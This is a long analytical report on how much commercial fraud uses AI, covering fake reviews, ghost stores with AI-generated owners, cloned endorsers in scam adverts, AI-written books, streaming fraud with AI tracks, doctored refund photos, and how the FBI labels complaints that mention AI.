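AI detectors count genuine and fake AI-written reviews together, and models like Alma Economics' count human-written and AI-written fakes together. These methods can therefore only put bounds on the share of reviews that are both fake and AI-written. In the Transparency Company's sample, 14% of reviews were fake and 3.2% were at least partly AI-written, so AI-written fakes could make up 0% to 3.2% of reviews. At least 10.8% of reviews, or about three-quarters of the fakes the company found, were fakes it did not identify as AI-written. This is the best evidence that most fake reviews in 2024 did not depend on AI, although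 the software may have missed some AI-written ones.

Three kinds of extra information could help to split the AI-written reviews into honest and fake ones.

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge shows that the reviewer bought the product. Of the AI-written reviews that Pangram found, 93% had it. Spero takes this as a sign that shoppers can no longer trust the badge, but the share would also be high if most of these reviews came from ordinary customers. The badge doesn't show whether a review is genuine, since a seller can refund a paid reviewer after the purchase.

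Star ratings allow a rough estimate of how many AI-written reviews are fake. Pangram found that 74% of AI-written reviews gave five stars, against 59% of human-written ones. If honest chatbot users rate products as other customers do, and every AI-written fake gives five stars, then 37% of the AI-written reviews were fake, since 37% plus 59% of the remaining 63% comes to 74%. But one-star reviews were 10% of AI-written reviews and 22% of human-written ones, which implies, under the same assumptions, that 55% of the AI-written reviews were fake. The assumptions therefore can't both hold, perhaps because happy customers are more likely to have a chatbot write their reviews. Still, taken at face value, these figures mean that 1% to 2% of Amazon's front-page reviews were AI-written fakes.

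Later removal is the weakest of the three. Researchers can record a set of reviews, flag the AI-written ones and check months later which are gone. But in the data Alma Economics used for training, Amazon had removed only 9% of the reviews on products with purchased reviews, so the fact that a review is still up is poor evidence that it is genuine.

Detectors probably also catch honest users more easily than fraudsters. A customer who pastes in a chatbot's answer has no reason to hide it. One review of an Arkansas law firm began "Here is the revised review", according to Law360. The words suggest an earlier draft, but it's unclear whether a client or the firm wrote the review. A review broker, though, can pay for a rewriting tool, and GPTZero missed two-thirds of GPT-4.1 reviews rewritten this way. The fake share of flagged reviews may therefore be lower than the fake share of all AI-written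 reviews.

### Have fake reviews become more common since 2022?

AI-written reviews have certainly become more common, since there were hardly any before ChatGPT. Some are fake. Lazzaro (2024), in *Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps*, reports research by DoubleVerify, an advertising verification company, on AI-written reviews that trick people into downloading harmful apps. But if sellers generate fake reviews that they would otherwise have bought, the total number of fakes may stay the same.

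Lerman and colleagues looked for new manipulation without using a detector. Using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared the week before with the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed experience, served as the control group. Compared with them, unverified reviews became more negative after these dates, with the one-star share rising by 0.34 percentage points and the five-star share falling by 0.46. The change came mostly after new models, not price cuts, and peaked three to five days after the event.

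The researchers favor the explanation that firms use AI more to attack competitors than to praise themselves, though they note that Trustpilot may just be better at removing fake praise. The pattern could also come from ordinary ChatGPT users, who get the new models too. An angry customer has more reason than a satisfied one to ask for help with a review. The researchers had also expected AI to make unverified reviews more uniform, but the reviews did not become significantly more alike in wording or change in length. The study therefore gives only weak evidence of AI-written fakes.

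The effect is also small. About 560,000 unverified reviews appeared in the ten weeks after the events, so an extra 0.34% would be roughly 1,900 one-star reviews. Lerman and colleagues stress that their method measures only the response to each change among reviews that survived Trustpilot's filters, so it can't show how common AI-written reviews are overall. They found no abrupt jumps in the total number of reviews over the two years.

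No sample tracks the fake share of published reviews from before 2022 to now. Alma Economics' estimate of 11% to 13% for Amazon products and the Transparency Company's estimate of 14% for services can't be compared to find a trend, because a rise of a few points would be smaller than the error in either estimate. Running the same model of reviewer networks on Amazon reviews from 2021 and from 2025 would measure the change much better. The model's errors would be similar in both years, and it doesn't depend on how the text reads, so fraudsters' switch to chatbots would not by itself make their reviews harder to find.

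## How is AI used in shops, adverts, books and music?

Besides writing fake reviews, people use AI to invent shopkeepers, impersonate endorsers, fill online bookshops, collect music royalties and support refund claims. Only music has a regular count of both AI-made items and the fraud among them. The French streaming service Deezer said in April 2026 that AI had generated more than 44% of the tracks it received each day, and that about 85% of the plays of AI tracks were fraudulent. The best figure for invented shops is several hundred complaints to an Australian regulator, which doesn't count AI cases separately. Most figures for AI-made refund evidence come from companies that sell fraud software.

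### Invented shops

Ghost stores, as Australians call them, are online shops that pose as small local businesses. The operator finds a wholesaler, usually in Asia, that will post cheap goods directly to customers, which is known as dropshipping. The operator uses AI to generate pictures of an owner and a workshop, writes a life story for the owner, and gives the shop a local name. They set up a website on a service such as Shopify and advertise a closing-down sale on Facebook and Instagram. Customers pay the price of handmade goods for factory-made ones. When complaints build up, the operator closes the site and opens another.

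Dropshipping is legal, but sellers can deceive buyers with a made-up story. In November 2024, a Facebook advert said that a cobbler named Henry was retiring after more than thirty years and selling his last handmade boots at up to 80% off. It included a newspaper page headlined "Henry's final farewell". Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the advertising industry's code, understood that Henry did not exist and that the pictures of him were AI-generated. The ASA asked the advertiser for evidence that Henry made the boots, that the workshop was closing and that the lifetime guarantee was real, but received no reply. It ruled against "Person(s) unknown", upholding all three challenges and a fourth about the missing business address.

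The ASA's ruling on Henry's Boots didn't depend on whether AI was used, because advertisers must be able to prove their claims. The ASA said only that the images "appeared" to be AI-generated. It told the unknown advertiser not to repeat the claims and referred the matter to its compliance team. A researcher can fairly record this as an AI case, but that label is based on how some of the pictures looked.

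*Visual investigation* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) found dozens of shops aimed at Americans still using AI images or videos of struggling owners, including George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps. A musician in Illinois bought flat caps from a "retiring craftsman" and added a tip, then learned that the caps were coming from mainland China. The investigation also found four nearly identical videos in which different middle-aged men, apparently in the same garage, read the same script. George's Caps didn't say whether George was real, and replied that foreign-made goods are not automatically inferior. That is true, but it doesn't help a customer who paid extra because he thought he was supporting a struggling owner.

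Some of the wording is older than the current image generators. In a separate ruling, the ASA quoted a November 2024 advert for Luxelle-London, in which "Margaret and Edith" were closing after years of "love and dedication" because of "the big giants". The advert that Katersky and colleagues quote from a supposed New York clothes shop uses both phrases. "Big giants" is odd enough that somebody probably copied it. If so, AI supplied new faces for an old script that cost nothing to copy.

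Sellers can also pose as local businesses without AI. Marble Muse, a handbag seller, called itself a "British brand" founded in London. In *Marble Muse*, the ASA noted that the London address appeared to be a house on a residential estate and that returns went to a warehouse in Asia. A flag icon and some street photographs were enough to mislead. Generated portraits help most when a shop claims to be a family business or to sell handmade goods, because customers are paying for the person behind it. The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* describes one such couple, "Eileen and Patrick", who had supposedly run a jewellery shop in Birmingham for 29 years. Experts judged their pictures to be AI-generated.

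The best count comes from Australia's national consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). The ACCC's *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses* estimates that the regulator received at least 360 reports about 60 online retailers from the start to the middle of 2025. The ACCC also publicly warned about four named sites. By the Black Friday sales in November, the Australian broadcaster ABC was reporting more than 700 complaints and about 150 ghost stores, according to Retail Systems' *Black Friday scrutiny as watchdog warns of deceptive sales*.

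That works out at five or six complaints per shop. The number of customers must be far higher, since six sales would not cover a shop's advertising. The counts also provide little information about AI use. The ACCC lists AI-generated pictures of the owners as one of ten warning signs, and its chair has said that ghost websites ["often"|S20] use them, but it doesn't say what share do.

The ACCC also describes sellers using generative AI in ordinary product listings to make goods look better than they are. This is a milder form of the same deception and probably leads to fewer complaints.

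A second Australian record is larger but covers every kind of shopping scam. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Australians report nearly $260m in losses as shopping scams surge* (2025) counts 9,628 shopping-scam reports involving a loss between January and September 2025, with A$8.6 million lost in total, or about A$890 each. The count will include some ghost-store customers, but others received a parcel and may not have reported it because they saw it as a bad purchase rather than a scam.

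Test purchases give a better idea of what customers receive. For *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, the consumer group Which? ordered from several boutiques that used AI in their promotion. It reports that every item came from China and none matched its pictures or description. Which? chose shops it already suspected, so the results don't show how many online boutiques are fake.

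Regulators can do little to a seller they can't identify. The ASA concedes in *Buyer beware* that when one site goes down, similar ones quickly replace it. The ACCC wrote to Meta and Shopify asking them to act. When Which? reported suspicious accounts, TikTok removed them, YouTube labelled a number of the videos as AI-generated, and Meta said it was investigating. Labels tell shoppers that the craftsman is artificial, but they don't close the shop. In June 2026 an Australian business owner tried suing Shopify, which hosts online shops. According to Jeweller's *Business owner takes legal action over ghost store scammers* (2026), he alleges that Shopify refused to remove two ghost stores that had copied his website and designs.

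### Adverts with cloned endorsers

Unlike invented shops, which need an unfamiliar face, investment scams usually need a famous one. The fraudster takes footage of a celebrity, clones the voice, and has the clone recommend a trading scheme. He then pays a platform to show the video as an advert. The platform's software shows it to more people like those who respond, so the fraudster doesn't have to find victims himself.

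Which? followed one set of these adverts, for a supposed investment called "Quantum AI". All the videos led to websites that asked for a name, phone number and email address. Fraudsters also built fake news pages in the style of the BBC and Which?. They can buy ready-made kits for such sites, and a salesman needs only a phone number to take over. The adverts are also AI-washing, because the product supposedly runs on AI.

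Supplement sellers do the same with doctors. In December 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact described TikTok videos in which altered footage of real health experts recommended supplements. One showed a University of Liverpool professor, a specialist in children's health, talking about the menopause. The American shop that the videos promoted said it could not control its affiliates, the outside marketers who earn commission on sales. An invented doctor is safer for the seller than a cloned one, because there is no real person to complain about being impersonated. Records based on complaints will therefore overstate the share of fakes that copy real people.

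According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, guidance from Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies the same code to an advert whether or not the advertiser used AI to make it.

Advertising platforms report the largest enforcement counts. Google said that in 2024 it suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts over scam adverts that impersonated public figures, often with AI, and that reports of such adverts then fell by 90%. Those suspensions were under 2% of the 39.2 million accounts it suspended that year for all reasons. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it could mean either that there were fewer fakes or that users no longer recognised them. Meta also cited user reports, telling Australian media in 2025 that reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in fifteen months.

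In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta replied that the estimate was rough and too inclusive, and that many of the adverts were legitimate. According to the documents, users saw higher-risk scam adverts an estimated 15 billion times a day. Meta said it had removed 134 million scam adverts so far that year. These two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a number of views and the second is a number of adverts.

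Reuters reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices. The removal count would therefore leave out an account that the software rated 90% likely to be fraudulent, even though Meta still earned revenue from it. The $16 billion in revenue covers adverts for all scams and banned goods, with or without AI, so it is at best a very loose upper limit on revenue from AI-made scam adverts.

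On 24 September, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses. It argued in its notice that platforms ["profit from optimizing online ads for third parties"|S8], legitimate or not.

MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) describes the document as an advance notice, the earliest stage of making a rule, and *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reports that it contained no specific changes. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau told WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, that "we just don't think that they're doing enough".

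Even a stricter rule might miss many of the adverts described here. The current rule covers impersonation of governments and businesses, so it does not apply to a cloned actor unless the advert also imitates a company. An invented doctor does not impersonate any real person. Other laws against deception still apply, but enforcing them depends on finding the advertiser.

### Mass-produced books

In book fraud, someone picks a subject that people search for, has a chatbot write a book about it, generates a cover, and uploads both to a self-publishing service such as Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing. Amazon prints copies to order, collects the buyers' money and pays the uploader a royalty. The misuse is passing the book off as the work of a human expert or a particular author.

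In August 2023 Jane Friedman, an American writer on the publishing business, found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and believed were AI-generated. Amazon at first declined to remove them because she had no trademark on her name, then took them down after she publicised the case. As with Singapore's car detailer, the person whose name was on the text could say at once that it was false. If a gardening guide is credited to an invented botanist, there is no such person to warn the reader.

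Amazon does not publish a regular count of AI-written books or of the books it removes. It asks publishers to declare AI-generated text but doesn't show their answers to shoppers. In September 2023 it limited each publisher to three new titles a day, which still allows more than a thousand a year. The best available figure comes from Originality.ai, which sells detection software. It scanned 558 books that appeared in Amazon's herbal remedies category in the first nine months of 2025 and judged 82% of them likely to be AI-written. Herbal remedies may be an extreme category, and the scan covered new titles, most of which may sell almost nothing.

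### Songs that only bots play

Fraudsters can make money from music without any customers, because streaming services typically set aside a share of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to plays. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, points out that this pool is finite, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for real musicians.

Suppose a streaming service shares $1 million among 100 million plays, or one cent per play. A fraudster then uses bots to play their own tracks 2 million times. With 102 million plays sharing the money, the fraudster collects about $19,600 and everyone else earns about 2% less per play. The service still pays out $1 million, and no single musician loses enough to notice, so complaints are almost useless as a record of this fraud.

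Michael Smith, of North Carolina, did this for about seven years. According to the 2024 indictment, he worked out the economics in an email to himself in October 2017:

- 52 cloud accounts with 20 bot accounts each made 1,040 listeners.
- At about 636 songs a day each, they would produce 661,440 plays a day.
- At half a cent a play, that was $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

A song with half a million plays a day and no fans would alert a streaming service's fraud team, so Smith needed an enormous number of songs with a few plays each. From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied them by the thousand. AI thus gave Smith a way to hide a scheme that already existed. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports that Smith eventually ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. At half a cent a play, his $8 million in royalties would have taken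 about 1.6 billion plays.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. The same article notes that others have described the case as the first US criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. On 6 October he was sentenced to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors had sought closer to four years, but Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that the industry welcomed the sentence as a deterrent.

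Smith's case does not fit everyday commercial misuse well, because he got his songs through a private arrangement before anyone could generate them with a cheap subscription. The headline of the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls the fraud "Super Intelligence-Assisted", so a search of headlines for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" would miss it.

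In early 2025, Deezer introduced software to detect fully AI-generated tracks, and it has published the results several times since.

| Date | AI tracks received | Share of all tracks received | Share of all plays | Share of AI-track plays that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 a day | 18% | Not given | Not given |
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 a day | 28% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
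| January 2026 | About 60,000 a day | 39% | 1% to 3% | Up to 85% (for 2025) |
| April 2026 | Over 2 million a month | Over 44% | 1% to 3% | About 85% |

The September row comes from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, the January row from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and the April 2026 row from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

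Dividing the number of AI tracks by their share of all tracks Deezer received gives the total, and subtracting the AI tracks gives the number of other tracks. That number stayed between roughly 75,000 and 95,000 a day throughout, so AI music seems to have added to human music, with little sign that it replaced any. This is the clearest evidence in any of these trades that AI adds items that would not otherwise exist.

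Deezer's figures are weak evidence that AI has increased the total amount of streaming fraud. Deezer found that 8% of all plays on its service in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 1% to 3% of plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for 0.85% to 2.55% of all plays, or between about a tenth and a third of the fraud. Most fraudulent plays therefore went to tracks that Deezer did not identify as fully AI-generated. Streaming fraud, like fake reviews, still depended mainly on older material.

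Deezer itself decides which tracks are AI-generated and which plays are fraudulent, and it publishes too little for outsiders to check either judgement. It also counts any bots it fails to spot as listeners. The 44% is a share of uploads, many of which may come from hobbyists who deceive nobody. A headline that gives only the upload share makes the problem look at least fifteen times bigger than the share of plays does.

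### Refund and insurance claims

Some customers deceive businesses by photographing a meal or a vase, using an image generator to add mould or a crack, and sending the result to customer services to claim a refund. According to Produce Business' *Growing Threat From AI Food Fraud*, food delivery is vulnerable because platforms often refund customers automatically and pass the cost on to the retailer. The company that approves the claim therefore doesn't pay for it.

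In late 2025 Wired reported an unusually clear case from China, in which a buyer sent a crab seller videos of crabs that had supposedly arrived dead. The seller noticed that the number of male crabs changed between videos and that one crab had nine legs. Police detained the buyer for eight days. Most sellers won't have such obvious errors to point to, and the Chinese merchants in the refund study described earlier had no reliable way to check an image.

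No regulator, police force or platform publishes a count of AI-made refund evidence. Produce Business cites 34 million AI images a day and an estimate that AI generates 71% of social media content, but neither figure measures refund claims. On refunds, it reports only that someone in the trade has seen "instances". AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, said that AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents it detected in September 2025, up from none the year before. That is a share of detected fraud among one vendor's clients. If one document in a hundred were fraudulent, AI receipts would be about one in 700 of all documents.

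AI use in insurance claims is no better documented. The insurer Allianz said that doctored images, videos and documents in British claims rose by 300% between 2021-22 and 2022-23. The figure includes edits made with any app, and most of the period came before image generators were widely available, so it can't serve as an estimate of AI use.

### What the schemes have in common

In all these trades, AI makes it easier to produce something that a platform or customer used to treat as a sign of effort, such as a portrait of the owner, a finished book, a catalogue of songs or a photograph of the damage. Fraudsters therefore lose little when an account is closed. The owner of a ghost store that closes after five complaints loses only a few pages of text and a web address, and Smith designed his scheme so that it didn't depend on any single listener or song.

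Getting paid is still the difficult part. Shops need a card processor, authors and musicians need the platform's royalty system, and people claiming refunds need a customer service desk to send the money. Deezer withholds royalties for plays it identifies as fraudulent, and the ACCC advises ghost-store customers to ask their bank to stop or reverse the payment.

Investment adverts are the exception. The platform collects the fraudster's advertising fee, but the victim sends money elsewhere, often days later and after several phone calls. Neither the platform, which could count the adverts, nor the victim's bank sees both the advert and the loss. Connecting them requires asking the victim, which happens mainly on fraud report forms.

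## How often do fraud complaints mention AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, or 2.2% of the total. The people who filed them reported losing $893 million, which was 4.3% of all reported losses. At least 71% of that money went to investment fraud. Only 0.4% was reported under undelivered or substandard goods, the category that would cover most ghost-store customers. A mention of AI doesn't mean that the fraudster used it.

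### How a complaint gets its AI label

Anyone who thinks an online crime has affected them can complain to IC3, including from abroad or on someone else's behalf. IC3 asks people to file even if they are unsure whether their complaint qualifies, and it receives almost 3,000 complaints a day. According to IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the form asks for the victim's contact details, the payments and total loss, whatever the victim knows about the offender, and an account of what happened. AI isn't on that list, so it normally enters the record only if the victim mentions it. IC3 doesn't accept attachments, so if a victim writes that a video looked AI-generated, the analyst has no video to check.

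Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and give each one a single crime type and an adjusted loss. They can then add extra labels, called descriptors, for things like cryptocurrency. This work is mainly meant to help investigators. IC3 combines related complaints into referrals for police and alerts banks to suspicious transfers, which helped freeze $679 million in 2025. An account number is much more useful for these tasks than knowing whether a chatbot wrote the messages.

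The AI label is new. IC3's state tables for 2024 have labels for cryptocurrency but none for AI, and the FBI's three-year comparison of complaints from people over 60 has AI figures only for 2025. The 2025 report, released on 6 April 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026), was the first to include a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026). Without an earlier figure, nobody can yet say whether the share of complaints that mention AI is rising.

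The FBI's definition of the AI label doesn't quite fit its own definition of a descriptor. A descriptor "relates to the medium or tool used to facilitate crime", but the AI label applies when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Three invented complaints illustrate the difference. In the first, a man lost money after watching a cloned celebrity recommend a trading scheme. In the second, a man paid for a trading robot that didn't exist. In the third, a woman who never received her boots mentions that she had asked a chatbot whether the shop was genuine. All three complaints refer to AI and could get the label, but AI was the fraudster's tool only in the first.

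The FBI words its cryptocurrency label as loosely as its AI label, but the cryptocurrency label is probably far more accurate. People who paid in cryptocurrency know that they did, and IC3 asks them for details of the transaction, whereas victims rarely know what software a fraudster used.

Some press coverage treated the label as proof that AI was used. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that $632 million of investment losses was "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", though nobody had confirmed this. The FBI probably encouraged the mistake by describing the labelled losses as having "a likely AI-nexus" in one place and as coming from scams "involving AI" in another. It also lists, next to the loss figures, ways criminals could use AI, and readers may mistake these examples for findings from the complaints.

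The examples in the coverage can also mislead. AARP, the American organisation for older people, illustrated the $893 million figure with voice cloning in "family in distress" calls and deepfakes in investment schemes. But the FBI puts losses to distress calls at just over $5 million, about 0.6% of that total.

### Which complaints mention AI

The table divides the AI-labelled complaints and losses in each category by that category's totals.

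| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of the type's complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of the type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and family emergencies | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Counterfeits and copyright | 63 | 2.6% | $10.1 million | 37.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
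| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 609 | 1.1% | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to wire money, has one of the lowest shares of complaints that mention AI. That share is hard to believe as a measure of AI use, because chatbots are good at writing convincing emails from a chief executive, and the FBI lists this as a use of AI in this kind of fraud. But an accountant who pays a false invoice sees only an ordinary email and has no reason to mention AI. Investment fraud has the highest share in the table. Its victims are more likely to see a strange video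 of a celebrity, and the investment may be advertised as running on AI. The shares probably reflect how visible AI was to victims more than how often fraudsters used it.

A few large cases can skew the percentages for losses. The 37.9% for counterfeits and copyright comes from 63 complaints averaging $160,000 each, so one or two big claims could account for most of it. Losses can also change sharply from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Reported non-delivery losses fell from $785 million in 2024 to $503 million in 2025, while complaints rose 14%.

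AI-labelled complaints also explain little of the recent growth in complaints. IC3 received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to HSToday, so the total grew by about 149,000 in 2025. Even if none of the crimes in the 22,364 labelled complaints could have happened without AI, they would account for only 15% of the increase. The same calculation gives 17% for investment complaints. Government impersonation complaints grew faster, by 87%, and AI-labelled ones account for under 2% of that increase. AI that victims didn't notice could have contributed much more, but the label doesn't capture it.

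### Two-fifths of the labelled complaints have no listed crime type

The AI-labelled complaints in the 26 listed crime types add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 (40%) short of the total, even though the FBI gives each complaint one crime type. The losses add up to $798.6 million, which is $94.8 million (11%) short.

The FBI's table of all complaints has the same kind of gap. The complaint types listed there add up to 768,452, about 240,000 short of the total, and their losses are about $580 million short. So the gap isn't an error specific to the AI figures.

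IC3's table for Alabama helps explain the missing complaints. It has an extra type, "No Lead Value", with 1,128 complaints and no losses. With that type included, the table accounts for 9,934 of Alabama's 9,936 complaints and all of its losses. The national tables probably leave this type out. Judging by its name, it covers complaints with too little information to investigate, though the FBI doesn't define it. The explanation is incomplete, because complaints without a listed type are 24% of the national total but only 11% of Alabama's. Perhaps the national share is higher because people who don't give their state also leave out other information.

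Complaints with no losses can't explain the missing $94.8 million, but a second inconsistency in the FBI's report suggests a likely reason. Its AI tables show 7,623 AI-labelled complaints that also involved cryptocurrency, with losses of $658.7 million, while its cryptocurrency tables show 8,712, with losses of $741.6 million. The $82.9 million difference makes up most of the missing money. The bureau warns that its statistics reflect one point in time and may change, so it may have compiled the AI tables on a different date from the headline totals, or from a narrower set of complaints.

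If so, around 1,100 of the missing complaints may be cryptocurrency cases with average losses of $76,000, many of which would probably belong under investment fraud. The other 7,800 or so would account for only $12 million in total. Even if all the missing money belonged to investment fraud, the AI-labelled share of investment losses would rise only from 7.3% to 8.4%.

Complaints with no listed type matter more for the headline count of 22,364. AI is mentioned in 3.7% of them, compared with 1.8% of complaints that list a type. If most of the complaints without a type gave investigators nothing to follow up, a large part of the headline count is weak evidence about fraud. The 1.8% figure is a better estimate of how often a complaint about an identifiable crime mentions AI.

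### The label misses AI use and also overcounts it

The FBI thinks its complaints undercount AI use because many victims don't realise the extent to which AI may be involved. It points out that investment complaints with a reported AI connection involved $632 million in losses, while all investment scams cost over $8 billion. The FBI is probably right, but this comparison can't show it, because the figures would look the same if fraudsters had used AI in only 7% of investment scams and every victim had noticed.

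Victims may not know that a scammer used AI. The scam networks that OpenAI banned used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and a victim who gets a fluent message can't tell who or what wrote it. Older victims may be worse at spotting AI. People over 60 mentioned it in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, even though investment fraud makes up a slightly larger share of their complaints. Among complainants aged 17 or under, the share was 2.7%. These figures are consistent with an age effect but don't prove it, because the age groups report different mixes of crimes.

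The label also includes cases in which the fraudster used no AI. The largest group is probably people who invested in a platform that claimed to trade using AI, like the "Quantum AI" scheme that Which? investigated. The fraudsters in that scheme also used AI-made videos, but others could sell a fake trading robot with only a website and a telephone. Complaints about an AI company's charges, or from an artist who thinks an AI company copied her work, would also mention AI.

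Nationally, 83% of AI-labelled losses also involved cryptocurrency. In Alabama, IC3 recorded 74 AI-labelled complaints that also involved cryptocurrency, with losses of $6.56 million. The state's other 117 AI-labelled complaints had losses of less than $100,000 in total, or about $820 each. This pattern fits both explanations, because cryptocurrency investment schemes use AI-made endorsements and chatbot conversations but also advertise AI trading. The label doesn't distinguish between the two.

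The formula for correcting AI detectors also works here if we treat victims as very unreliable detectors. It requires knowing how often victims mention AI when the fraudster used it, and how often they mention it when the fraudster did not. Nobody has measured either rate, so the table applies some invented rates to investment complaints, 6.0% of which mention AI.

| Victims who mention AI when the fraudster used it | Victims who mention AI when he did not | Implied share of investment complaints in which the fraudster used AI |
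|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 58% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% |

All four rows fit the published figure, so the true share could be below 6.0% or many times higher, depending on rates that the FBI could at least partly measure. It could read a random sample of 400 labelled complaints and record whether AI was the fraudster's tool or part of his sales pitch, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. To learn how many victims failed to notice AI, it would need evidence from the fraudsters' side, such as chat logs or seized computers.

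Adding two questions to the complaint form would also help. One would ask whether the victim saw, heard or read anything they believed was AI-made, and the other whether the seller claimed that the product or investment used AI. The answers would still rest on victims' impressions, but the FBI could at least count AI-washing separately.

Repeat complaints create a smaller error. IC3 tells people who have more to report to file a new complaint. Someone who learns a month later that the celebrity in a video was fake would file a second complaint, and only that one would mention AI. The FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can, so repeat complaints affect the complaint counts more than the loss totals.

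### The complaints closest to everyday misuse

Investment fraud accounts for the largest share of the losses, and the FBI says that organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia, which force trafficked people to work for them, run most cryptocurrency investment fraud. Non-delivery, counterfeit, employment and fake-support fraud look closer to the conduct of small sellers and petty fraudsters. Together these four types account for 9% of AI-labelled complaints (1,937) and 5% of AI-labelled losses ($45.8 million). They also include many cases unrelated to small traders.

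Non-delivery is the complaint category that best matches AI-made shops. It would include the Illinois musician who bought flat caps from an invented craftsman, if he complained to IC3. But it also includes sellers who shipped goods and were never paid. The average loss across all non-delivery complaints was about $8,900, compared with roughly US$560 in Australia's shopping-scam reports. Customers who overpaid by fifty dollars for boots probably don't think to contact the FBI. The 609 labelled complaints are therefore a poor guide to how many Americans AI-made shops deceived.

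The employment category is even harder to interpret. The FBI defines employment fraud as a person losing or laundering money while believing they have a genuine job, which describes a fake job offer. But its section on AI describes applicants who use cloned or altered voices in online interviews to get hired and gain access to a company's network. The 691 labelled complaints may include both kinds of fraud, and only fake job offers resemble everyday commercial misuse.

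Fake support scams often come from large call centres. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI broke up one such network near Delhi. Losses linked to the network in victims' complaints to IC3 came to $48.7 million, about two and a half times the AI-labelled losses for this category nationwide in the US. A call centre with hundreds of victims doesn't depend on an AI voice tool, though anyone can buy one and try the same scam alone.

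The 63 counterfeit and copyright complaints may include some about AI-made books sold under a real author's name, but they could equally include disputes with AI companies over training data.

The FBI's records contain at most a few hundred complaints that clearly involve the kinds of shops, books and sellers described earlier. The numbers are low because of who complains to IC3 and why, and would be about as low even if AI-made shops were common.

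### What other complaint records contain

The FTC's Consumer Sentinel, a larger database, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC's headline figures for the year cover types of scam and methods of payment, but not AI. Impostor scams are the largest category, with $3.5 billion in losses and nearly one in three fraud reports, according to the FTC. Fraudsters could have used cloned voices or chatbots in many of these scams, but the figures don't show how often they did.

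Applying IC3's 7.3% rate to Sentinel's investment losses, which AARP gives as $7.9 billion, yields about $580 million, but this isn't a second, independent estimate. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that Sentinel takes reports from nearly 180 data sources, including other government agencies, so some of the same victims may be in both databases. The rate may also differ between the two, because Sentinel's average loss is about $5,300 per report, compared with $20,700 at IC3, and people who lose less may be more or less likely to mention AI.

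Sentinel's totals are hard to compare over time. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) says the database added 70 data sources in 2025. If those are among the nearly 180 sources, about two in five were new that year. Orrick reports that the FTC called the rise in losses "substantial", but some of that rise may come from the new sources. Part of it also comes from a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review. If the FTC introduced an AI label now, it would have to separate real changes in AI use from changes in who supplies the reports.

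Australia's counts of ghost stores and shopping scams don't show whether AI was used either. The ghost-store count is still more useful than IC3's non-delivery figure for studying invented shops, because it covers only the scheme in which AI-generated owners appear.

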